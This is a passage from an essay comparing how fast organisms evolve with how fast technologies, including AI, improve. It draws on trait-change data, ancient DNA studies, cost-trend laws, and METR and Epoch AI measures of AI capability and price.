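Lambert's animals changed fast, but they are hardly exceptional. Sanderson and colleagues (2022), in *The pace of modern life, revisited*, analysed 7,338 estimates of trait change in wild populations. The collection has since grown to 9,263 records from 428 species of animals and plants, as Gorné, Hendry and colleagues (2025) describe in *PROCEED v6.1*. The typical record covers 45 years, none covers more than 500, and the collection excludes deliberate breeding.

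People cause some of the fastest changes, especially through harvesting and pollution, and populations that people have introduced to new places also change faster than others. McGill University's *Uncovering the underlying patterns in contemporary evolution* (2022) gives the example of tufted hair grass, which became 80% more tolerant of zinc in 26 years. Over the same period, Perreault's lines give a change of about 3% for a typical animal trait and 8% for a typical artefact. The comparison is loose because tolerance isn't a length, but living things under strong pressure can clearly change faster than most archaeological artefacts.

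On average, though, the human influence is smaller than such cases suggest. Sanderson and colleagues found only a small absolute difference in rate between disturbed and natural populations. Zachary Wood, a member of the team, put it more strongly in Marthakis's *Mind the Gap*, saying that human effects double or triple the speed of evolution and that pollution makes it ten times faster. The two descriptions are compatible because doubling a low rate adds little in absolute terms.

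More seriously, these records mix evolution with plasticity. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* reports that traits in wild stocks of harvested fish have changed about four times faster than in models of evolution. If the models are roughly right, evolution accounts for only about a quarter of the change. But populations under heavier fishing changed faster in both the models and the wild, so fishing probably causes some of the change.

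Fast evolution may also be hard to sustain. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* draws on field studies of birds that have begun to migrate, lay or nest earlier as the climate warms. Their timing moved by a median of 0.022 standard deviations a year. With generations of two to four years, that is 0.044 to 0.088 standard deviations per generation. In simulations, the lower rate exceeded the maximum a population could sustain in about two-thirds of cases, and the higher rate exceeded it in 86%. This comparison assumes that the birds' shift is genetic. If they are merely responding to warmer springs, the limit doesn't apply in the same way.

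### Recent changes in human genes

Biologists have several reasons to expect human evolution to be slow. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* lists long generations, small breeding populations in the past and the wait for useful mutations. A useful mutation also begins as a single copy and takes a long time to become common.

Suppose that each copy of a new gene variant gives its carrier 1% more children. The ratio of the new variant to the old one then grows by 1% per generation. In a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies of the gene, a single new copy would need about 1,000 generations to reach half of the total, or 25,000 years if a generation lasts 25. Chance may well eliminate it long before then. But if migrants bring in the variant, so that it starts at 10%, it reaches half in about 220 generations, or 5,500 years. Mixing between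 populations can therefore greatly speed up human evolution.

In 2007, a team led by the anthropologist John Hawks argued that human evolution had recently sped up. According to *Human evolution didn't slow down. It accelerated*, published in Aporia, a magazine that champions genetic explanations of human differences, the team estimated how quickly new variants had appeared in the human genome and found that the pace rose more than a hundredfold when farming replaced hunting and gathering. A growing population has more births and therefore more mutations, so new variants would appear faster after farming even if selection were no stronger. The hundredfold rise also doesn't mean that bodies or brains changed a hundred times faster.

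Another problem is that recent selection is easier to detect than ancient selection, because the marks that selection leaves in the DNA of living people fade with time. In *Localizing Recent Adaptive Evolution in the Human Genome*, Williamson, Hubisz and colleagues (2007) used such marks in samples from African Americans, European Americans and Chinese people to identify 101 regions with very strong evidence that a useful variant had recently spread.

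DNA from ancient skeletons lets geneticists measure more directly how common a variant was at different times. The main obstacle to detecting selection is that a variant can also become common by chance or because people who carried it moved in. Pandey, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe*, searched 708 samples spanning 7,000 years for traces of selection that population mixing and chance had obscured. Akbari, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA*, used DNA from 8,433 people who lived in the past 14,000 years to look for variants that had consistently become more or less common.

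Two years later, the same group published a study of nearly twice as many people, 15,836. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) identified 479 variants that natural selection had very probably favoured or suppressed in Europe and parts of the Middle East over the past 10,000 years. Earlier work on ancient DNA had found only about 21 such cases, according to Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought*. The new study also supports the idea of an acceleration, with selection becoming stronger after farming spread and stronger again in the Bronze Age, about 5,000 years ago.

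Many of the variants concern immunity, skin colour or disease. Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026) gives examples of how little lasting change recent human evolution can produce. One variant linked to male baldness has been declining for 7,000 years, which the researchers estimate has lowered the share of men who go bald by 1% to 2%. A variant that makes people more susceptible to tuberculosis became more common before declining over the last 3,000 years. Another that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis began to spread about 6,000 years ago but has been declining for the last 2,000.

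Selection also accounted for only about 2% of all the changes in how common genetic variants were, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Natural selection is accelerating, massive DNA study finds*. Migration, mixing and chance caused most of the rest. So selection could have accelerated considerably without the genome as a whole changing much faster.

The finding most relevant to the rate-of-change argument is also the least secure. Combinations of genetic variants associated today with more schooling, higher household income and higher intelligence scores became more common over the 10,000 years studied. The researchers warn against reading this as an improvement in people's mental abilities. Household income in the modern sense did not exist in the Bronze Age, and a variant associated with long schooling today may have spread for a different reason.

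Iain Mathieson, an evolutionary geneticist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Infobae that he found the evidence for individual variants solid but had reservations about the conclusions on complex traits. Shamil Sunyaev of Harvard Medical School said it was very hard to guess the biology behind the statistical signal. The study gives good evidence that human genes have kept evolving, but it can't show whether people have become cleverer.

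### How slow is human biology?

Human evolution hasn't stopped, and it may have been faster in the past 10,000 years than before. It is slow mainly because our generations are long and selection rarely pushes a trait in one direction for long.

Many populations couldn't sustain the rate per generation at which the birds that now nest earlier have evolved. If people evolved at that rate, with 25 years to a generation, a trait would take about 280 to 570 years to move by one standard deviation. If height increased at even the slower of these rates for 10,000 years, the average person would be about three metres tall. No such increase happened, so over thousands of years the lack of a steady direction matters more than any limit on how fast people can evolve.

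Human generations are so long that human evolution is negligible over a few decades. Dooling's longest forecast for AI was 37 years, or about one and a half generations. Even at the faster of the two rates, people would gain about 0.13 standard deviations in that time, or roughly a centimetre of height. Premise 1 is therefore safe for human genes over the periods the forecasts cover. It is less safe for human bodies and abilities, which can change without genetic change, as the height of Gingerich's students may have done.

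## How fast technologies improve

Premise 2 of the rate-of-change argument is that technology changes fast. Perreault's measurements of arrowheads and pots are weak evidence for it because they cover only size, and the argument depends on technologies getting better quickly. Most technologies with long records get cheaper or better by a fairly steady percentage each year, but the percentage is usually small. Computing is a rare exception, and Vinge, Dooling and Hawking all took their figures from it.

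### Measuring improvement

Measuring how fast solar panels improve requires a property that means the same thing every year, such as the price of enough panel to generate one watt in full sunlight. Researchers correct the prices for inflation, plot their logarithms against time and fit a straight line, which is called a performance trend. If the points lie near the line, the price has fallen by about the same percentage each year, and the slope gives that percentage.

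Few technologies have such a convenient property. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit as their measure because they could find it for dozens of products, from beer to transistors. They acknowledged that no single number describes a technology, since one car may be faster and another cheaper. The unit can also change over time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point to television sets, which have improved so much that the price of one set leaves out much of the progress.

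### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law, which Dooling applied to computing power, began as a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip by Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel. Researchers now use the name more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e⁻ᵐᵗ

Here t is the time in years, B is the cost at the start, and m sets how fast the cost falls.

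Wright's law is older and leaves time out of the formula. Theodore Wright proposed it in a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes. In his version, cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B × x⁻ʷ

Every doubling of x therefore lowers the cost by the same percentage. Wright attributed this to workers gaining experience and getting better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only the manufacture of a fixed design, so his law was originally about making the same aeroplane more cheaply, not designing a better one. The cost of Ford's Model T also followed the law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

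If Moore's law is right, improvement depends only on the passing of time. Under Wright's law, it stops when people stop making the product. Yet the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 lamps, the total doubles every three years, and the cost of a lamp halves every six:

| Year | Lamps made so far | Cost of a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 3 | 2,000 | $71 |
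| 6 | 4,000 | $50 |
| 9 | 8,000 | $35 |
| 12 | 16,000 | $25 |

The cost of the lamps falls by 29% every three years, which fits Moore's law. Cumulative production doubles over the same period, so the cost also falls by 29% with each doubling, which fits Wright's law with w = ½. Whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, as eᵍᵗ, both laws fit equally well and w = m/g, where m is the exponential rate at which cost falls. For the lamps, m is 0.116 per year and g is 0.231 per year.

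Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of their 62 technologies, and that the measured values of w were close to m/g. The two laws give different forecasts only if production stops growing exponentially. If the lamp factory keeps making 8,000 lamps every three years, as it did in the last three, it will have made 48,000 by year 24. Wright's law then gives a cost of $14 per lamp, and Moore's law gives $6. So if Wright's law is the better description, a forecast about computers depends partly on how many computers people keep making.

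### How well the trends predict

Nagy and colleagues tested these laws and four other formulas by fitting each one to the data up to a given year, forecasting later costs, and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated the test with different cutoff years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Judging by the errors they report, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

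The test was slightly biased toward Wright's law. The law gives the cost at a certain level of production, not in a certain year, so a real forecaster would also have to predict production. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did as well.

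Farmer and Lafond tested whether forecasters could estimate in advance how large their errors were likely to be. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so forecasts further ahead tend to have larger errors. The researchers made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew about as fast as the model predicted. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically.

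The same method can forecast when one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond imagined an energy source that in 2013 cost a third as much as solar panels and never got cheaper. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, so they would catch up in about 11 years (ln 3 ÷ 0.10). Both costs are in the same unit and the starting gap is known, information that a ratio of darwins leaves out. The date is still only a best guess. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

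Their results probably make technological progress look more dependable than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster can't know in advance whether a new technology will turn out like those 13. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was also some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to check.

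### Computers and cookers

Farmer and Lafond's data include two household appliances, the electric cooker and the gas cooker. The table compares them with some of the other technologies, using percentages and halving times calculated from the rates Farmer and Lafond report. The memory in the table is DRAM, the standard working memory of a computer.

| Technology | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
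|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Computer memory | −36% | 1.5 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | −8% | 9 years |
| Electric cookers | −2% | 35 years |
| Gas cookers | −1% | no clear trend |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | cost rose |

At these rates, an electric cooker becomes about a third cheaper in twenty years, while computer memory becomes about 8,000 times cheaper. The gas cooker was one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, because they couldn't rule out that its price had no trend. Dooling's joke compares appliances with orangutans, but he had computers in mind, and cookers have improved far more slowly.

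Even the electric cooker changes much faster than the orangutan, though. On Perreault's line, a typical animal trait changes by about 3% in twenty years, while the price of the cooker changes by a third. The comparison is loose because it sets a price against a size, but premise 2 doesn't depend on computers if it means only that technologies change faster than animals.

Computers matter when the argument depends on how much faster technology evolves than biology. The median rate among the 53 improving technologies is about 7% a year. Only DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, computer memory and laser diodes improved at more than 12%, and all five improved at 30% or more. Information technology is unusual in how fast it improves. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates as saying that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". They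 disagree that it is rare, since even beer production follows Moore's law.

Their data cover only the technologies for which somebody kept records. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Chris Magee tried to cover nearly everything. They sorted US patents into 1,757 domains, each made up of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They then used the position of each domain's patents in the citation network to estimate how fast the domain's performance was improving.

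The average rate of improvement was 19.2% a year, but 82.7% of the domains improved by less than 25% a year, a rate that doubles performance in about three years. 201 domains, or 11%, were improving faster than computer chips. Many of the slowest involved household articles and hand tools. In the published version of the study, which MIT News described in *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the rates range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a type of system that exchanges information over several channels.

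These are estimates, and the highest ones are the hardest to check because most domains that improve faster than chips are based on software and algorithms. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured improvement in software over long periods. An earlier MIT study had direct measurements for only 30 domains, covering less than 15% of US patents. The three researchers also have a commercial interest in the method, since they have applied for a patent on it and founded a company to develop it. Still, their estimates follow the same pattern as the cost data, with many technologies improving slowly and a few improving very fast.

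The slow improvement of cookers undermines the broad claim that technology in general is improving rapidly, but it barely weakens a forecast about thinking machines, because such a forecast is about computers. Anyone who supports the broad claim only with examples from computing has picked some of the fastest-improving technologies.

### How fast is AI improving?

Improvement in AI capability is distinct from the falling price of chips. AI capability has no natural unit like the watt, so researchers have had to devise their own measures.

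One of the best-known measures of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is likely to complete half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how fast the model works, so the model itself may need only a few minutes.

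In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a new set of software tasks. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The recent rate would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year, and the longer-run rate by about 3.6.

However, METR's test can no longer reliably measure the newest models. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for that model. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks couldn't give reliable values above 16 hours, and it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a value of "at least" 16 hours. METR didn't regard its June figures as robust either. A correction in March had also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The doubling time from January is therefore a poor guide to progress during the rest of the year.

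The rate also depends on whether models write out their reasoning before they answer, as most recent ones do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models do without this step on 43 sets of test questions. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, so written reasoning may not account for the whole difference in rates.

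The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one Capabilities Index. Its figures from September 2026 show the best score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier analysis gave about 15 points a year since April 2024. The trend is steady, but the index has no natural zero, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. For the same reason, nobody can convert the trend into darwins or meaningfully compare it with the percentage by which memory improves.

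### What AI costs

Prices have a natural unit, but researchers still disagree about how fast AI is getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running a model through a standard test to get a given score. Among the models offering the best value, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but 1.7-fold for the lowest.

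Some of this progress came from cheaper hardware and some from stronger competition between sellers. After removing both effects, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the price about threefold a year. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes one for image recognition, where the computing power required for a fixed result halves every nine months, falling about 2.5-fold a year. Another estimate, for 2012 to 2023, excludes improvements whose benefit depends on a system's size and gives an efficiency gain of only about 9% a year.

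Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also found a much slower fall in price. Zhu compared list prices across the market from January 2025 to July 2026 and estimated that the price per token (a short piece of text) for a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when capable new models went on sale. The price didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

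A tenfold fall is a fall of 90%, so the two studies' estimates are far apart. The studies cover different periods, and Gundlach and colleagues followed the best-value models while Zhu included the full range on sale. These differences don't settle why the estimates diverge, because Zhu reports that even the cheapest models for a given capability fell in price more slowly than earlier studies had found.

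Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the tests used to measure capability. When Zhu left out six tests whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed. But the estimated fall in price, which depends on how much better one model is than another and not only on their order, was roughly halved under two of the three methods for handling measurement error.

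People who use AI for work care more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. Zhu could not establish that finished tasks had become cheaper at a given quality. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimated that the price of a task had fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that matter most for their estimate, so the data can't confirm or refute it.

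The main measures of AI progress give these rates:

| What researchers measured | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Length of software task completed half the time (METR, January 2026) | doubles every 89 days |
| Length of task completed half the time without written reasoning | doubles about once a year |
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | rises 14 to 15 points a year |
| Price of a given test score, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | falls 5- to 10-fold a year |
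| Price per token at constant capability (Zhu) | falls about 40% a year |
| Price of a finished task (Zhu) | no clear fall |
| Cost of running the most capable models (Gundlach and colleagues) | rises 3- to 18-fold a year |

The last row is consistent with the falling prices above it. Last year's performance gets cheaper, while the newest models cost more to run because they are larger and do more reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured improvement on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. Someone who always bought the best model would have seen scores rise about twice as fast as someone on a fixed budget.

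## How change arises and spreads in organisms and in technologies

The measurements show that technologies usually change faster than organisms, but not why. In both cases new variants appear, others inherit or copy some of them, and a few spread through a whole population. People can speed up each of these steps in technology. They change designs on purpose, learn from strangers as well as parents, survive the failure of designs they abandon, and take parts from unrelated inventions. But bacteria share some of these advantages, and for most of history tools improved slowly even though people had all of them.

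### Where new variants come from

Genetic variation starts with mutations, many of which are copying errors in DNA. About 70 new ones arise in each person, according to *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology*. Sexual reproduction then shuffles existing variants into new combinations. Neither a mutation nor a new combination is more likely to occur because an animal needs it.

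Even so, a species as numerous as ours produces many new variants. About 130 million human births a year bring around 9 billion new mutations, or about three for every letter in the genome. If a useful variant needs only one changed letter, it takes longer to spread than to first appear.

Tools change partly through guided variation, in which people deliberately alter what they have learned and pass on the altered version. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, explain the value of small changes with an argument that the statistician R. A. Fisher first made about genes. If a bow is 10 centimetres too short, a random change of 1 centimetre improves it half the time. A random change of 30 centimetres always makes it worse, because the bow ends up either 40 centimetres too short or 20 too long. Random changes can therefore help only if they are small. A bowyer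 who understands why the arrows fall short can choose the right direction every time and can risk a bigger change.

Designers also discard many bad ideas on paper or in a computer simulation, which is the advantage that Vinge saw in human thought.

### What the next generation inherits

Selection changes a population only to the extent that offspring inherit what made their parents successful. Biologists calculate the change with the breeder's equation:

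R = h²S

S is the difference in average between the individuals that breed and the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that reappears in the offspring, and R is the resulting change from one generation to the next.

Suppose a drought kills most of the finches on an island, and the survivors' beaks are on average 0.5 millimetres deeper than the population's average before the drought. If heritability (h²) is 0.7, the next generation's beaks will be on average 0.35 millimetres deeper than before the drought. The other 0.15 millimetres are not inherited because some survivors had deep beaks for reasons other than their genes, such as good food when they were young. Boyd and colleagues cite Peter and Rosemary Grant's research on Darwin's finches as the classic study linking beak shape to success in survival and breeding.

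Nothing that a finch learns during its life adds to R. For tools, a rough version of the equation would need another term:

R = h²S + g

Here g is the average improvement that makers add between learning a design and teaching it. Even if apprentices choose their masters at random, so that S is zero, the tools improve by g with each round of teaching.

For this reason, many writers call cultural evolution Lamarckian. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed in 1809 that organs grow stronger with use and that offspring inherit the gain. Darwin accepted a version of this idea, but it lost support once biologists understood genes. Whether it describes culture depends on what one treats as a tool's genes. A dent in a kettle doesn't appear in the next kettle from the same factory, just as a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscle he built at work. A change to the factory's drawings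 carries over to later kettles, but a drawing is more like a gene than like a muscle.

Passing on what one has learned can save a great deal of time. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated agents that did better the more closely their string of bits matched a string in their environment. Lamarckian agents, whose offspring inherited what the parents had learned, adapted fastest when learning required few resources or the environment changed quickly. When learning required many resources, agents that relied on mutation and selection adapted faster than the Lamarckian ones.

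Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010) point out in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics* that the large brain people need for learning is demanding to maintain. However, it lets them learn from almost anyone. Most animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, while people also pick up skills from siblings, friends and strangers, and prefer to copy those who are successful or respected. Biologists call the passing of genes or ideas between contemporaries horizontal transmission, and it lets them spread without waiting for the next generation.

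Learning a technology from another culture isn't always quick. Stephen Jay Gould wrote that an artisan might capture another culture's major achievement after five minutes with a wheel or a snowshoe. Foster and Evans (2019), in *Promiscuous Inventions*, think he underestimated how hard it is to work out from a finished object how to make it. They suggest that five years as an apprentice would probably be enough, which is still much less than a human generation.

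Inventors can also take ideas from a machine that nobody has built for a century, as long as a drawing or an old example survives. When a species dies out, by contrast, its distinctive genes are lost.

Cultural inheritance, however, is less reliable than genetic inheritance. Cells copy DNA extremely accurately, but learners have to infer a skill from what they see, and most end up worse at a difficult craft than their teachers. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Polar Inuit lost the kayak and the bow and arrow when a plague killed everyone who knew how to make them. Migrants from Baffin Island later brought both back.

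Large and well-connected populations should lose fewer skills, because they have more experts to copy. A study of ten societies in Oceania found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, but two earlier analyses, mostly of peoples in northern North America, found no such relationship. Boyd and colleagues suspect that frequent contact between those groups hid the effect, since a small group with many neighbours can learn from all of them.

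### Failures and the cost of selection

Every organism between an ancestor and its distant descendants had to survive long enough to breed, so a lineage can't easily pass through a much worse form on its way to a better one. Engineers, by contrast, can build a prototype, watch it fail and try again.

Shipbuilders even tolerated a worse design in everyday use. Large medieval ships in the Mediterranean steered with quarter rudders, which were blades mounted on the sides. One such rudder from the late thirteenth century was 18 metres long and weighed 11 tonnes. The sternpost rudder, which hangs from hinges at the back of the ship, arrived from the Baltic in the fourteenth century. At first it made ships harder to handle because it sat in the turbulent water behind a blunt hull. Shipbuilders used it anyway, presumably because the old rudders had become so unwieldy. Over the next few centuries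 they streamlined the stern and added masts whose sails helped with steering. Technology therefore has more room for bad intermediates than biology does, although the ships in between still had to be good enough to sail.

Natural selection has a cost of its own, and in 1957 Haldane tried to calculate how far that cost limits the speed of evolution. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, retrace his reasoning. He counted selective deaths, meaning the extra deaths that occur because individuals lack a favoured gene variant. Offspring that such individuals fail to have also count. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, the number in each generation is

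s(1 − p)N

where s is the variant's advantage and p is the share of the population that has it. Over the whole time the variant takes to replace its rival, the total is about

N × ln(1/p₀)

where p₀ is the share that had the variant at the start. If one individual in 10,000 had it, the total is 9.2 times the population. For organisms with two copies of each gene, such as humans, it is typically about twice that. The size of the advantage hardly matters, because a weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations to do its work.

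Haldane allowed for selective deaths equal to 30 times the population for each replacement. He guessed that a species could sustain a selection intensity of only about 10%, which roughly means that one death in ten is selective. At that rate, the deaths needed for one replacement take 300 generations (30 ÷ 0.1) to accumulate, or 6,000 years if a generation lasts 20 years. Several variants can spread at once, but on average no more than one could complete its spread every 300 generations.

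The proteins of different species later turned out to differ more than Haldane's limit seemed to allow. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of these differences were neutral, so they had spread by chance and required no selective deaths. More recent research suggests that selection may explain a large share of them, so the limit is worth re-examining.

Warren Ewens found a flaw in Haldane's calculation, which compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every favoured variant at once. No such individual is likely to exist, so Ewens used the best one expected in a population of a million. For variants with a 1% advantage, one replacement could then follow another about every 20 generations. John Maynard Smith argued that a single death can help several favoured variants spread, although his model assumed that the survivors could always breed fast enough to refill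 the population.

Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein kept the idea of a limit but based it on how many spare offspring a population produces. If each adult has k offspring that escape other causes of death, the average gap between replacements is at least

ln(1/p₀) / ln k generations

With k at 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, the gap is 97 generations. With k at 2, it is only 13.

Haldane's 10% is therefore crucial. Matheson and colleagues checked it against an experiment in which researchers grew 517 genetic varieties of thale cress, a small weed, in eight sets of conditions. The share of deaths due to selection ranged from 8.5% to 95%. The conditions were not natural, and a plant that scatters many seeds can withstand losing far more offspring than a woman who has a few children. Haldane's limit still looks too strict, but loosening it doesn't make human evolution fast, because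 even 13 generations take more than 250 years.

People can replace a tool without anyone having to die or remain childless. This takes money and retraining, and a rich society can replace a design everywhere within a few years.

### Borrowing parts from other lineages

Sexual reproduction combines genes from two parents, nearly always of the same species, so a bat can't acquire feathers by breeding with a bird. The sternpost rudder, by contrast, probably combined a type of rudder from Norse trading ships with the iron hinges that smiths had developed for castle and cathedral doors.

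The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in 2009 that new technologies generally arise as combinations of older ones. Foster and Evans build on this idea with a model in which an invention can have any number of parents. Their example is the Bessemer process for making steel, which combined pig iron, a blast of air through the molten metal to remove impurities and, eventually, a furnace lining of limestone or dolomite. An invention that only adjusts an existing technique has one parent.

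Combination can speed up change because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. A hundred parts make 4,950 different pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. Most pairs are useless, and someone still has to find the good ones. *The virtue of innovation* (Kell and Lurie-Luke, 2015) likens small improvements to mutation and disruptive inventions to recombination, because a search that combines distant ideas explores a wider range of possibilities than one that alters a single idea slightly.

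The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge tried to draw the family tree of the cornet, a brass instrument similar to a trumpet, using the methods biologists apply to fossils. The blog post *Cornets* (2013) recounts that his early tree of 36 cornets looked more like a bush, because new features turned up in many lineages at once. Around 1855, for example, the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's flared end from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. Other makers copied him, and some added the change to older models still on sale.

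In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets, in which branches can join as well as split. They began with a tree, used a computer program to add links between branches, and kept a link only if at least one feature in a separate analysis supported it. According to *Cornets*, other researchers probably could not repeat this mixture of methods. In their 2007 paper, Tëmkin and Eldredge also drew the history of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, as an ordinary tree, but a later study treated that history as a network.

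Borrowing has limits in technology as well. Crafa (2015) observes in *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* that designers freely take features from other languages, but a program that mixes Java and C++ commands will not run. Designers have to redesign the borrowed feature to fit its new language.

### How long a new variant takes to spread

A simple model shows how much these differences matter for speed. Suppose that a new variant spreads by replacing an old one, and that the change in its share p in each unit of time is

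rp(1 − p)

where r is the rate of spread. This is the logistic equation. Spread is slow at first because few individuals have the variant, and slow at the end because few still lack it. For a gene, r is roughly its advantage per generation. For a tool, r measures how readily people who don't have it take it up from people who do.

Under this equation, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises by r in every unit of time. When the variant is at 0.1%, one individual in 1,000 has it, so the odds are 1 to 999. At 99.9%, they are 999 to 1. The passage from one to the other therefore takes

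(2 × ln 999) / r = 13.8 / r

units of time. Here are the results for a human gene, a bacterial gene and a tool:

| What spreads | Rate r | Time from 0.1% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene with a 1% advantage | 0.01 per generation of 20 years | about 1,380 generations, or 27,600 years |
| Human gene with a very large advantage | 0.5 per generation of 20 years | about 28 generations, or 550 years |
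| Bacterial gene with a 1% advantage | 0.01 per generation of 30 minutes | about 1,380 generations, or 29 days |
| Tool | 0.5 per year | about 28 years |

The tool spreads a thousand times faster than the human gene with a 1% advantage. A factor of 20 comes from the length of a human generation, as the gene with the very large advantage shows. The remaining factor of 50 comes from the assumption that people favour the tool much more strongly than selection favours the gene.

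These rates are illustrations, but some real rates are close to them. The strongest signal of selection in human DNA that Boyd and colleagues mention is for the variant that lets many northern Europeans digest milk as adults. It became fairly common in about 5,000 years. If it rose from 0.1% to half the population in that time, its advantage was about 3% per generation. Richerson and colleagues say that a successful idea or practice can sometimes spread through an entire population within one generation, about as fast as the tool in the table.

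The bacterial gene, however, spreads more than 300 times as fast as the tool, even with an advantage of only 1%. Dooling's joke about orangutans would have come out very differently with bacteria.

### Fast bacteria and slow tools

Besides short generations, bacteria share another advantage with technology. They take up genes from other bacteria, including distantly related ones, so their family trees have tangled branches like the cornet's. The contrast between vertical inheritance in nature and horizontal inheritance in culture really applies to animals like us.

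Human cultural traditions sometimes branch with little mixing between them. Foster and Evans cite a 2006 test in which Mark Collard, Stephen Shennan and Jamshid Tehrani found that branching trees fitted cultural data as well as they fitted biological data. Language differences, limited contact and suspicion of outsiders can keep a craft within one community for generations. Modern engineers face fewer of these barriers, and published patents and papers let them borrow ideas from people they have never met.

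Technologies face other obstacles to change, though. Crafa points out that new versions of a programming language usually have to run programs written for the old ones, so designers keep outdated features, which Crafa compares to vestigial organs, for years after telling programmers to stop using them. The need for compatibility, or the market power of one company, can also keep people using a technology after a better one exists. Economists call this lock-in, and it reduces r in the logistic equation, sometimes to zero. Crafa adds that when a new element is adopted, it can completely redirect a technology, whereas established solutions in biology are seldom replaced.

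Boyd and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the role of deliberate design. They argue that populations, rather than individuals, invent complex tools. In the 1840s, the British explorer Sir John Franklin and his men spent two winters trapped in Arctic ice, including one at King William Island. Inuit had lived around the island for centuries using snow houses, caribou-skin clothing and seal-oil lamps. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work out how to live there, but they failed, and all of them died.

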